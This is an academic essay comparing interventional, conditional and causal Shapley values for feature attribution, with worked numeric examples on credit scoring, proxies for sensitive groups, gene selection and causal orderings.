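Defenders of conditional values reply that these values satisfy Shapley's own dummy property, which is defined on the value function v. In the model f = x₁, feature 2 is not a dummy player, because knowing it changes the expected output. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) also states the property in terms of v when applying it to model explanations. Janzing and colleagues, like Sundararajan and Najmi, accept that conditional values satisfy this version, but object that people care about the model f, not v.

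Defenders of conditional Shapley values also argue that a feature should get credit for the information it carries. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, say that conditional values represent a model's dependence on the information in each feature rather than its algebraic dependence. Someone who knows only x₂ would predict ρx₂, so feature 2 is informative even though the model ignores it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls this the "indirect influence" debate and notes that some auditors want such credit because it can help show that a model relies on a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders use neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

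Sundararajan and Najmi respond that the axioms have "no natural interpretation" for the conditional value function, but this is too strong. For that function, the dummy property means that a feature gets no credit if knowing it never changes the expected output. If f = x₁ in the earlier coin-toss example, knowing x₂ does not change the expected value of x₁, so feature 2 gets zero. Datta and colleagues themselves explain the dummy property in terms of information, saying that a feature should have no influence if it "never offers information" about an outcome, although their own measure is about the model's use of a feature.

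The reply shows that conditional values are coherent, so Shapley's axioms alone cannot rule them out. However, these values may credit a feature for redundant information. In the model f = x₁, feature 2 adds nothing once x₁ is known, and it gets credit only because the Shapley value also counts the orders in which feature 2 is added first. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes two senses of irrelevance. A feature may contribute nothing when all the other features are available, or intervening on it may leave the expected prediction unchanged. Feature 2 is irrelevant in both senses, but its conditional attribution is still ½ρx₂.

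The objection also applies to anyone who reads conditional values as a description of how the model uses its inputs, because even their sign can mislead. Suppose the model is 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, with the same correlation of 0.5 and the same input (1, 2). Feature 2 has a negative weight and an above-average value, so it lowers the output by 1 relative to when x₂ is at its mean, and its interventional attribution is −1. Its conditional attribution is +0.625, because a high x₂ makes a high x₁ more likely. A developer who relied on the conditional value could miss that the model penalises high values of x₂.

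There is some evidence that people find the interventional approach easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to Shapley values computed by drawing each missing feature separately, which are the same as interventional values for additive models. Clarity ratings do not measure whether the analysts interpreted the attributions correctly, but they suggest that explaining how a model responds to its inputs is a natural way to present attributions.

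## The case for conditional Shapley values

Supporters of conditional Shapley values want to explain a prediction by the information in its features. In their view, leaving a feature out means not knowing its value, so v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's output given only the values of the features in S.

### The best guess from partial information

Aas and colleagues defend the conditional expectation on these grounds. Suppose we know x_S and have to guess the output f(X) with a single number c. The expected squared error is

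E[(f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S] = Var(f(X) | X_S = x_S) + (E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − c)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c is the conditional expectation. A different guess can be best under a different measure of error, and Aas and colleagues mention the conditional median as an alternative. For a linear model with normal features, the conditional mean and median are the same.

The recurring example has f = 3x₁ + x₂, a correlation of 0.5 and the input (1, 2), where the actual output is 5. From x₂ alone, the conditional guess is 5 and the interventional guess is 2. Over all inputs, the mean squared error is 13 with neither feature known, 9 for the interventional guess from x₂, and 6.75 for the conditional guess from x₂.

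The interventional guess can even be less accurate than always guessing the average output. For the earlier model 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ with the same correlation, guessing the average gives an error of 7.75. The interventional guess from x₂ is −0.5x₂, with an error of 9. The conditional guess is x₂, with an error of 6.75.

This affects global scores that measure how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify abalone as young or old from eight physical measurements, most of them tightly correlated. The interventional method gave one measurement a large negative share of the model's accuracy. The same can happen in a linear model such as 3x₁ − 0.5x₂. We can split its output variance between the features by multiplying each feature's attribution by the output's deviation from its mean and averaging the product. The interventional shares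 are then 8.25 and −0.5, and the conditional shares are about 7.16 and 0.59. The conditional shares are never negative, because extra information cannot make the best guess worse on average.

Frye and colleagues also compared the two kinds of guess on random subsets of features. The interventional guesses had a mean squared error of 0.0344 on census data and 0.0448 on images of handwritten digits, compared with 0.0250 and 0.0121 for the conditional guesses. The lower error of the conditional guesses is unsurprising, because they came from a second network trained to minimise it, but the size of the gap shows how much the known features helped to predict the rest.

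If the model is the best possible predictor of an outcome Y, then v(S) is the best prediction of Y from the features in S, so conditional Shapley values describe how informative each feature is about Y. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, where a random forest predicted from ten yes/no answers whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed global Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values.

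For linear regression, this agreement follows from algebra. Hooker and Mentch show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that when a regression is refit without one feature, each remaining feature's weight changes by the dropped feature's weight times the remaining feature's slope in a linear regression that predicts the dropped feature from the others. Refitting the recurring example without x₁ gives 2.5x₂, which is also the conditional v({2}). Conditional values therefore give the same results as retraining without the need to refit the model. Like retraining, they have the drawback of describing the data as well as the model in use.

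Some authors treat the conditional version as the default. Enouen and Liu call it "the value of theoretical interest" and describe the other two versions as practical simplifications, because Lundberg and Lee derived them in that order. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* says that the conditional version has become standard, although *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of popular software default to the interventional one. Neither the order of derivation nor common usage is a strong reason to prefer the conditional version.

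The best-guess argument is better, but it depends on treating a left-out feature as unknown, which is natural in some settings. Beechey and colleagues, who explain the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, ask how an agent would act if it could observe only some features of its surroundings. They prove that the conditional average is the closest policy to the original, in mean squared error, among all policies that use only those features. A lender's model, however, always receives every feature, so no one has to guess its output. Someone who only wants to know how the model responds to its inputs can reject the premise that a left-out feature is unknown.

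### Inputs that cannot occur

To compute interventional values, software usually runs the model on inputs that mix the known features of one case with the remaining features of another. Many of these mixtures are impossible. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses gender and pregnancy. A common test of feature importance shuffles the pregnancy column, which makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, extend the criticism to SHAP and mention mixtures such as retired children and people who left school before they were born.

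The training data contain no such cases, so training has not constrained the model's predictions for them. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid interventional values.

Near-duplicate measurements show how serious it can be. Suppose a clinic measures every patient's height twice. Heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the difference between a patient's two readings has a standard deviation of 1 cm. A model predicts lung capacity in millilitres as

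30 × first reading + 10 × second reading − 2,800

For a patient with two height readings of 190 cm, the prediction is 4,800 ml, 800 ml above average. To evaluate v({1}), the interventional method pairs the first reading of 190 cm with other patients' second readings. If heights are normally distributed, the two readings differ by more than 3 cm in about 97% of these pairs, compared with 0.3% of real pairs.

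Suppose we add a rule to the model. If the readings differ by more than 5 cm, the model ignores the second and multiplies the first by 40. The rule affects fewer than one real patient in a million but most of the artificial pairs. This patient's prediction stays the same, but the interventional attributions change from (600, 200) to about (799, 1). The conditional attributions are about (401, 399) with or without the rule.

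### Why additive models are less exposed

The added rule is an interaction, because the effect of the second reading depends on the first. Without it, the model is linear and the impossible pairs do no harm. The average output over all the artificial inputs is

v({1}) = 30 × 190 + 10 × 170 − 2,800 = 4,600

which depends on the second reading only through its mean. One could compute this without ever forming a pair. In any additive model, the attribution gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)] likewise uses one curve and one column of data, and evaluates the curve only at values that the feature actually takes. Odd combinations of features therefore cannot distort the average.

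Hooker and Mentch's own results support this reply. They proved that shuffling a feature in a linear regression gives an importance score that depends only on the feature's weight and spread, whatever its correlation with other features. They also simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked all the features correctly.

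Some recent criticisms are therefore too broad. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* says that every non-trivial permutation-based importance measure suffers from extrapolation, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* says that the interventional choice inflates the importance of correlated features. Neither problem affects the interventional Shapley values of an additive model, but the model itself has to be additive. Although the true relationship in Hooker and Mentch's simulation was linear, the forests and networks still went wrong because they behaved differently where there were no data.

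Frye and colleagues' most striking experiment also depends on interactions. They generated data with 20 features that normally all lie near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A forest-based detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation should have given the five largest attributions to the first five features. The interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. An additive model could not have detected these outliers, because each feature on its own has the same distribution among outliers as among normal cases, which makes the average additive score the same for both groups.

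Additive models also resist a form of deception that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes. Researchers have built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanation hides the discrimination. Such a model has to detect unusual combinations of features, which requires interactions that an additive model lacks.

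Part of the objection still applies to additive models, because the training data may not show the separate effects of two features. Suppose the clinic's model had weights of 20 and 20 instead of 30 and 10. Its predictions would typically change by only about 10 ml, so ordinary noise in the lung measurements could make it hard to tell which model is better. Yet the interventional attributions would change from (600, 200) to (400, 400), while the conditional attributions would hardly change. If the second reading were an exact copy of the first, no amount of data could distinguish the two models.

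Frye and colleagues see it as an advantage that conditional values give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all possible data. A supporter of interventional values can reply that the two models are still different functions. If someone mistyped the first reading by 10 cm, one model's prediction would be off by 300 ml and the other's by 200 ml. Interventional values correctly describe this difference, but they do not show whether the data gave any reason to prefer one set of weights.

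Interventional attributions can also describe changes that nobody could make. Suppose a model uses both age and its square:

4 × age − 0.04 × age²

The model 4 × age − 0.04 × age² is linear in its two inputs, age and age squared. If ages average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the marginal method gives a 70-year-old +80 for age and −92 for age squared. Both numbers are correct for the function, but a person's age cannot change while its square stays fixed. The conditional method gives −6 to each input, because either one determines the other. The sum is −12 under both methods and is the more useful number, so it makes sense to report age as one feature.

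### Credit for proxies

A model can treat groups differently without using group membership as an input, as Datta and colleagues showed with their classifiers. Conditional Shapley values can reveal this because they violate the dummy axiom.

Suppose a lender takes 50 points off the score of anyone who lives in a certain neighbourhood. Applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and 80% of group A live there but only 20% of group B. The average deduction is 25 points. For a member of group A who lives in the neighbourhood, the attributions are:

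| Version | Neighbourhood | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −25 | 0 |
| Conditional | −17.5 | −7.5 |

Knowing only that an applicant belongs to group A lowers the expected score by 15 points relative to the average. Once the neighbourhood is known, group membership does not change the expected score. The Shapley value for group membership is the average of these two contributions, −7.5 points.

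Frye and colleagues demonstrated the argument on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its interventional global value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that the interventional method can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

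An additive model can also hide such dependence. It cannot behave differently on artificial inputs, but training can move weight from a sensitive feature to other features that predict it. If one feature is an exact copy of the sensitive one, moving all the weight to the copy reduces the sensitive feature's interventional value to zero, but changes neither the predictions nor the conditional values.

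However, credit for a sensitive feature does not show that anyone built the model to use a proxy. The lender might have chosen the neighbourhood because its houses flood, or because it wanted to exclude group A. The function, the data and therefore the conditional attributions would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the lender's records or a test of whether the neighbourhood predicts losses within each group.

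The credit also does not show that the proxy harmed a particular applicant. A member of group A who lives elsewhere loses no points, but still gets −7.5 for group membership and +32.5 for neighbourhood. The −7.5 reflects what one would expect of group A in general. An auditor who wants to measure the disparity can compare the average deductions, which are 40 points for group A and 10 for group B. This 30-point difference is easier to interpret than a Shapley value, which also depends on the other features in the explanation.

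### Testing the conditional methods

To estimate conditional values, Aas and colleagues kept Kernel SHAP's procedure for averaging over subsets and proposed four ways to replace its assumption of independence:

- The Gaussian method treats the features as jointly normal. It estimates their means and covariances from the training data, then draws the missing features from the resulting conditional distribution.
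- The copula method first converts each feature to a normal scale, draws values there, and converts them back. This allows for skewed features.
- The empirical method reuses training rows, giving more weight to those whose known features are close to the input's. A bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a very large bandwidth, all rows count equally and the method becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP.
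- The combined method uses the empirical approach when at most three features are known and one of the other two when more are known, because close matches become rare.

Their simplest test was the simulation described earlier, with a linear model and three equally correlated normal features. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.98 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome. They ran ten batches, each with 2,000 new training points and 100 test points, and measured the average absolute difference between each method's attributions and the exact conditional Shapley values.

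Kernel SHAP performed well with independent features but was less accurate than every other method when the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate, as expected for normal features. The ranking was similar when the outcome was a sum of step functions and the model was a set of boosted trees. With ten skewed features, the best combined method reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20.

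These results show that the new methods approximate conditional values well, but not that conditional values are the right target, because the study used them as the ground truth. A method that computed interventional values perfectly would also have scored badly. In the three-feature test, the exact interventional and conditional values differ by about 0.05 on average at a correlation of 0.05, and by about 0.31 at 0.5. The difference falls to 0.11 at 0.98 because the features are then almost equal and have equal weights, so both versions give them similar credit. Janzing and colleagues' experiments had the opposite bias, since they took the interventional formula as correct.

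Aas and colleagues acknowledge that explanations generally have no ground truth, which is why they used simulations. But they then rely on the simulations to judge explanations of real predictions. They applied Kernel SHAP and the combined method to a boosted-tree model of mortgage default with 28 features, sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most according to the combined method and lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP. They trust the combined method's answer more because of its accuracy in the simulations, but this reasoning works only for someone who already wants conditional values.

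## The case for choosing by the question asked

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. They call interventional Shapley values "true to the model" because these describe how one particular function responds to its inputs, and conditional values "true to the data" because these also reflect how the features vary together. Interventional values suit a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the bank's model. If a biologist fits a model to find out which genes affect a disease, conditional values are more suitable, because the biologist could have used any other model that predicts as well.

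*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* makes a similar distinction with one model and one dataset. The model outputs the first of two binary features and ignores the second. It could be predicting reoffending from previous offending and race, or a heart attack from a high heart rate and obesity. Each feature is 1 half the time, and the two agree in 70% of cases. When both are 1, the interventional values are (0.5, 0) and the conditional values are (0.4, 0.1). The paper argues that the defendant's explanation should give race a value of zero, but the patient's should give obesity some credit because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

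The example shows that the function and the data do not determine which version to use. But the hospital half of the argument also assumes that obesity affects heart rate. Obesity would get the same conditional value of 0.1 if it had no effect on heart rate and a third factor caused both.

The label "true to the data" is also slightly overstated, because conditional values depend on the model too and can describe the data only as well as the model does. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent features, x₁ + x₃, but the model is f = x₁. The conditional value of x₃ is zero at every input, although x₃ matters as much to the outcome as x₁ does if the two vary equally.

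### A feature left out of the model

Chen and colleagues tested their thesis in three studies of linear models. The first used a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. In about 77% of pairs of one person who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the person who died.

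Chen and colleagues then explained the model in three ways. The interventional value for body mass index was zero. Conditional values for the four features in the model were similar to the interventional ones, with small differences due to correlation. When body mass index was added as a fifth feature to explain, it received conditional credit and the other features became relatively less important. By efficiency, any amount that body mass index gains must reduce the other four features' combined total by the same amount.

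Chen and colleagues suggest that such credit could reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, although they note that an auditor could also find the stand-ins by checking correlations. The study has no measure of success, so it cannot show which version is better, but it confirms on real data that conditional values depend on which columns the analyst includes.

### Lowering a predicted risk

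The second study did have a way to compare explanations. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order, recording the predicted log-odds of default after each step. They considered a ranking better if it made the log-odds fall faster, and the interventional ranking did far better than the conditional one.

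For a linear score, this result is guaranteed. Setting feature i to its mean changes the log-odds by

wᵢ(E[Xᵢ] − xᵢ) = −φᵢ

where φᵢ is the interventional Shapley value. Ranking features by this value therefore means ranking them by the very quantity that the test measures, and no other ranking can lower the log-odds further with the same number of replacements. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result, but they present the experiment as evidence for their hypothesis. Only the size of the gap depended on the data.

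The recurring example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 2) with a correlation of 0.5, illustrates the test. The output is 5. The interventional values are (3, 2), so feature 1 ranks first, and setting it to its mean lowers the output to 2. The conditional values are (1.75, 3.25), so feature 2 ranks first, but setting it to its mean lowers the output only to 3.

A different replacement rule can reverse this result. Suppose we replace a feature with its mean given the other feature, because people can rarely change one thing in isolation. The mean of x₁ given x₂ = 2 is 1, which is already its value, so replacing feature 1 leaves the output unchanged. The mean of x₂ given x₁ = 1 is 0.5, so replacing feature 2 lowers the output by 1.5. The conditional ranking is now the better guide to which feature to replace first.

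An applicant wants to get approved, not to become average, so neither rule describes what they would want to do. In the lender's model, 500 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments, an applicant who earns the average of 60 gets an income attribution of zero, yet earning 10 more would add 20 points. For an applicant who wants to know how to raise their score, the weights are more useful than either kind of Shapley value.

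*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* raises a related objection, using the model 2 − (x − 1)² with a standard normal feature. At x = 1 the output is 2, the average output is 0, and the feature's attribution is 2. Someone who wants a higher output might read the positive attribution as a reason to raise x, but the output is already at its maximum. The model is additive because it has only one feature, so the objection applies to additive models with curved terms. In a linear model, raising a feature that is above its mean and has a positive interventional value always raises the output.

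### Finding the genes behind a response

In the third study, Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value over many samples. At every cutoff in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, and both did better than a random order.

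This is a fairer test than the loan study because the list of true genes does not come from either formula. A plausible cause of the result is that the Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so when several genes carry nearly the same signal, it tends to keep one and drop the others. If it drops the true gene, that gene's weight and interventional value are both zero. All the dropped genes tie at the bottom of the interventional ranking, but their conditional values can still be nonzero if they are correlated with the genes the model kept.

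However, the advantage of conditional values depends on the Lasso's mistakes. If the model had been exactly the function that generated the response, only the 40 true genes would have had non-zero interventional values, so the interventional ranking would have been perfect. The conditional ranking could have been worse. Suppose the response is x₁ + x₂, where the two genes are independent and standard normal, and a third gene with no effect of its own always equals their sum. The third gene's conditional value is half of the total, and each true gene's is half of its own term. The average absolute conditional values are 0.40 for each true gene and 0.56 for the third, so the gene with no effect ranks first. The average absolute interventional values are 0.80 for each true gene and 0 for the third.

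Chen and colleagues also got a similar improvement without conditional values by fitting an elastic net, which adds to the Lasso a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If two genes are identical, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) make the same predictions and have the same absolute sum, but their squares sum to 4 and 2, so the elastic net's penalty is lower when the weight is shared equally. Using interventional values, they found more of the true genes with the elastic net than with the Lasso, and they judged this approach about as effective as conditional values for the Lasso.

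For a linear model with normal features, the weights that turn deviations from the mean into conditional values are the same for every input, so they need to be computed only once. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of features, which is impossible with 1,000 genes, so Chen and colleagues estimated the weights from 1,000 samples. This took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

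The gene study therefore supports spreading credit among correlated features when one distrusts a sparse model's weights. It gives weaker support for conditional Shapley values, because using a different model achieved much the same result with far less computation.

### The objection that both choices are flawed

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes the choice between the two value functions as a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how the features are related, and they change when one adds redundant features. Interventional values rely on inputs that cannot occur.

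Chen and colleagues reply that this catch-22 is not a critical flaw in Shapley values, because each version is meaningful in the right context. Half of it, the concern about impossible inputs, matters little for linear models, because such inputs do not distort their interventional values.

Choosing by the question asked is a weaker answer to the objection to conditional values. An analyst who knows that a question is about the data still doesn't know whether to include body mass index, or a column that nearly duplicates another. Anyone asking a question that calls for conditional values therefore also has to specify the list of features.

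The other objections in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concern the people who read explanations. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, whereas Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average. The average may not correspond to any real case. The lender's average applicant, for example, has missed half a payment. An applicant who earns 50, has missed one payment and scores 560 is more likely to ask why someone else got a loan. Baseline Shapley can answer that by comparing them with a successful applicant who earns 70, has missed no payments and scores 640. It attributes −40 to income and −40 to missed payments.

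A harder problem is that users may not know what the Shapley values mean. The paper cites research in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. It also cites an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Choosing a version by the question asked will not help a reader who mistakes the result for the answer to a different question. However, the paper recommends developing explanation methods for specific uses, which is close to what Chen and colleagues propose.

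### Splitting each conditional value in two

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* tries to remove the need to choose. When a feature joins the known set, the conditional value function changes for two reasons. The feature's actual value replaces its expected value, and the expected values of the features still missing may shift. For a linear model, the two changes are

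model part: wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ | x_S])

dependence part: Σ wⱼ(E[Xⱼ | x_S, xᵢ] − E[Xⱼ | x_S]), summed over the features j still missing

Averaging each part over all orders splits the conditional Shapley value in two. In the recurring example:

| Part | Joins first | Joins last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, model | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1, dependence | 1 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
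| Feature 2, model | 1 × (2 − 0) = 2 | 1 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Feature 2, dependence | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The parts add up to the conditional values, with 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 for feature 1 and 1.75 + 1.5 = 3.25 for feature 2. Most of feature 1's conditional value comes from the model's use of x₁, while nearly half of feature 2's comes from the information x₂ provides about x₁.

The model part satisfies the dummy axiom, so it is 0 for any feature the model does not use. In the court example, race has a model part of 0 and a dependence part of 0.1, so the defendant can see that the model does not use race. The patient can see from the same two numbers that obesity is associated with a higher prediction through heart rate. The split can also separate opposing trends that the plain conditional value would combine. In a random forest that predicted forest fires in Algeria, the model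 part for rain fell as rain increased (rank correlation −0.88), while the dependence part rose (0.75).

The model part differs from the interventional value. In the recurring example, the model parts are 1.5 and 1.75 and the interventional values are 3 and 2, so the two measures rank the features differently. The model part measures how far a feature is from what the known features would predict, which depends on the data. At the input (0, 2), feature 1 equals its mean and its interventional value is 0, but its model part is −1.5, because 0 is low for a case with x₂ = 2. The paper's claim that its split gives insight into the model equivalent to that of interventional values is therefore too strong.

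The paper illustrates the difference with the example of a mayor who wants to raise house prices and uses a linear model of prices in the Boston area. For 200 random towns, the experiment set the features with the most negative attributions to their means. Prices rose most under the interventional ranking, less under the model parts and least under the conditional values. When the experiment instead set the features to their means given the features not yet changed, the model parts did best. The paper acknowledges that both results follow from the formulas for any linear model, so the experiment illustrates the definitions but does not test them.

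Like conditional values, the split requires knowing the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. The paper estimates this distribution by assuming either a joint normal distribution or a copula, and recommends interventional values when no reasonable estimate is available. For a linear model, someone who can estimate conditional values could also report them alongside the interventional ones, which require almost no computation and are easier to interpret than the model parts.

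### Causal Shapley values

The hospital example depends on whether obesity raises heart rate, and neither interventional nor conditional values take this into account. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v(S) as the expected output after someone sets the features in S to their values in the real world:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues used the same notation for the interventional value function, but they imagined changing a number entered into the model, which does not change the other inputs. Changing the feature in the real world also changes whatever it causes. If obesity raises heart rate and nothing else links them, the causal Shapley values in the hospital example are (0.4, 0.1). If a third factor causes both, the values are (0.5, 0).

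In the recurring example, at least four causal structures are compatible with the same data:

| Causal structure | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|
| A common cause affects both features | (3, 2) |
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | (3.25, 1.75) |
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | (1.5, 3.5) |
| The features affect each other | (1.75, 3.25) |

If the features are dependent because of a common cause, setting one does not change the other, so the causal values equal the interventional ones. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.5, but setting x₂ to 2 leaves the expected value of x₁ at 0. Feature 1 therefore contributes 3.5 when added first and 3 when added last, averaging 3.25. Feature 2 contributes 2 when added first and 1.5 when added last, averaging 1.75. If the features affect each other and have reached equilibrium, Heskes and colleagues treat setting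 a value like observing it, which gives the conditional values.

Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect effect, and the split described above is a non-causal version of theirs. If feature 1 causes feature 2, feature 1 has a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of 0.25, and feature 2's value of 1.75 is all direct. A feature that the model ignores can still get credit, but only for an indirect effect.

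Heskes and colleagues demonstrate causal Shapley values with a boosted-tree model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Interventional values explained both predictions similarly, mostly by temperature. Causal values distinguished the two days by giving more of the credit to season, since 13 degrees is warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural because people tend to explain events by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances. That seems right for someone who wants to understand bike rentals, but someone checking how the model uses temperature might prefer the interventional values because they explain the two days similarly.

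The analyst has to supply a partial order of feature groups rather than a complete causal diagram. The analyst also has to say whether dependent features within a group share a common cause or affect each other. The method needs an estimate of the joint distribution, which Heskes and colleagues assumed to be normal. For the bike data, they put the long-term trend first, then season, then the weather. They treated the weather variables as affecting one another because they could not say how these were related.

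A mistake in the causal order can substantially change the attributions. In the recurring example, reversing the arrow between the features changes the attributions from (3.25, 1.75) to (1.5, 3.5), which reverses the features' ranking. The mistake cannot be detected from the data, because the data are the same whichever way the arrow points.

Even people who agree on the causal structure can disagree about the attributions. Asymmetric Shapley values, an alternative, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If feature 1 causes feature 2, only one order remains, and the values are (3.5, 1.5). Heskes and colleagues warn that adding a causal link of zero strength can make these values jump. In their example, a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent 0/1 features is 1, and adding such a link changes the attributions from (¼, ¼) to (0, ½). This jump cannot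 happen in an additive model, where independent features contribute the same amount in every order.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that causal Shapley values credit a feature for influence it inherited from its cause. In their example, X₁ is random between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus an independent amount, and the model outputs the larger of the two. At the input (1, 2), causal Shapley values are (0.75, 1.25), although half of X₂'s value came from X₁. Their method intervenes on causal links instead of whole features and gives (1.5, 0.5). In the recurring example, with feature 1 as the cause, it gives (3.5, 1.5), the same as the asymmetric values.

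Sun and colleagues prove that, of the methods they compare, only theirs meets four requirements, but those requirements assume that inherited influence belongs to the cause. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a doctor directly changed X₂ has no reason to subtract the inherited part.

Chen and colleagues hoped that rewriting a model in terms of independent factors might avoid the dispute, because the interventional and conditional values would then agree. In the recurring example, we can write x₂ = 0.5x₁ + z, where z is independent of x₁. The model becomes 3.5x₁ + z, and at the input (1, 2) both versions give 3.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to z. But we can also write x₁ = 0.5x₂ + u, where u is independent of x₂. The model is then 2.5x₂ + 3u, and x₂ gets all 5 points. We no longer have to choose a value function, but we still have to choose the factors, and that choice may again depend on which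 feature causes which.

### Naming the value function

Two papers from 2026 ask authors to be explicit about what they compute. *Null importance* considers what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, and argues that the value function determines which notion of irrelevance a Shapley value uses. The notions it lists include causal, conditional and baseline versions, and one based on prediction error. It advises against comparing two methods in a benchmark unless both target the same notion. The LendingClub study did not follow this advice, since it scored conditional values by how well they predicted the effect of changing inputs.

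The same paper shows that familiar fairness criteria correspond to different notions of irrelevance. The lender in the earlier example deducts points from anyone living in a neighbourhood where most of group A lives. Group membership is irrelevant to the function but not to the distribution of scores, so the lender fails demographic parity, which requires scores to be independent of group. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing someone's group would not change their score, so whether the lender satisfies it depends on whether group membership affects where people live. If it does, and nothing else links the two, a member of group A in that neighbourhood gets a causal Shapley value of −7.5 for group, the same as the conditional value. If only a common cause links them, the causal value is zero.

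A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still be relevant, even in the sense that the value function implies. *Null importance* notes that positive and negative contributions can cancel in causal Shapley values, although it has no evidence that this is common. For example, suppose the model is f = x₁ − 4x₂, where feature 1 causes feature 2 and their correlation is again 0.5. Setting feature 1 first changes the expected output by x₁ − 2x₁ = −x₁, and setting it last adds x₁. These contributions cancel, so feature 1 has a causal Shapley value of zero at every input, even though the model uses it and changing it affects the output.

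The paper proves that a feature gets a causal value of zero if setting it never changes the expected output, whichever other features are already set. A feature whose total effect is zero can still get a nonzero value. With f = x₁ − 2x₂ and the same causal structure, setting feature 1 alone leaves the expected output unchanged, but its causal Shapley value is ½x₁ because setting it after feature 2 adds x₁.

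Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value without a stated value function "underdetermined". They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. The fourth item is the value function used, whether interventional, conditional, single-baseline or another. Other items cover the model output, feature definitions, reference data and sampling error. For tabular data, they recommend using interventional values by default and also discussing conditional values when the correlation between features is structural, such as when one column is a function of another.

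When two explanations disagree, an analyst should first check that both explain the same output and the same features, then compare their value functions and baselines, and then estimate the sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between methods. In the recurring example, the second check is enough to explain why one analyst reports (3, 2) and another (1.75, 3.25).

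A model report that follows the checklist can still mislead. In a sample entry for a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey report a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, and warn that interventional values understate the two features' joint effect. Their model is a set of boosted trees, but the warning would be wrong for an additive model in which these two features are independent of the others, because both versions would then give the pair the same total.

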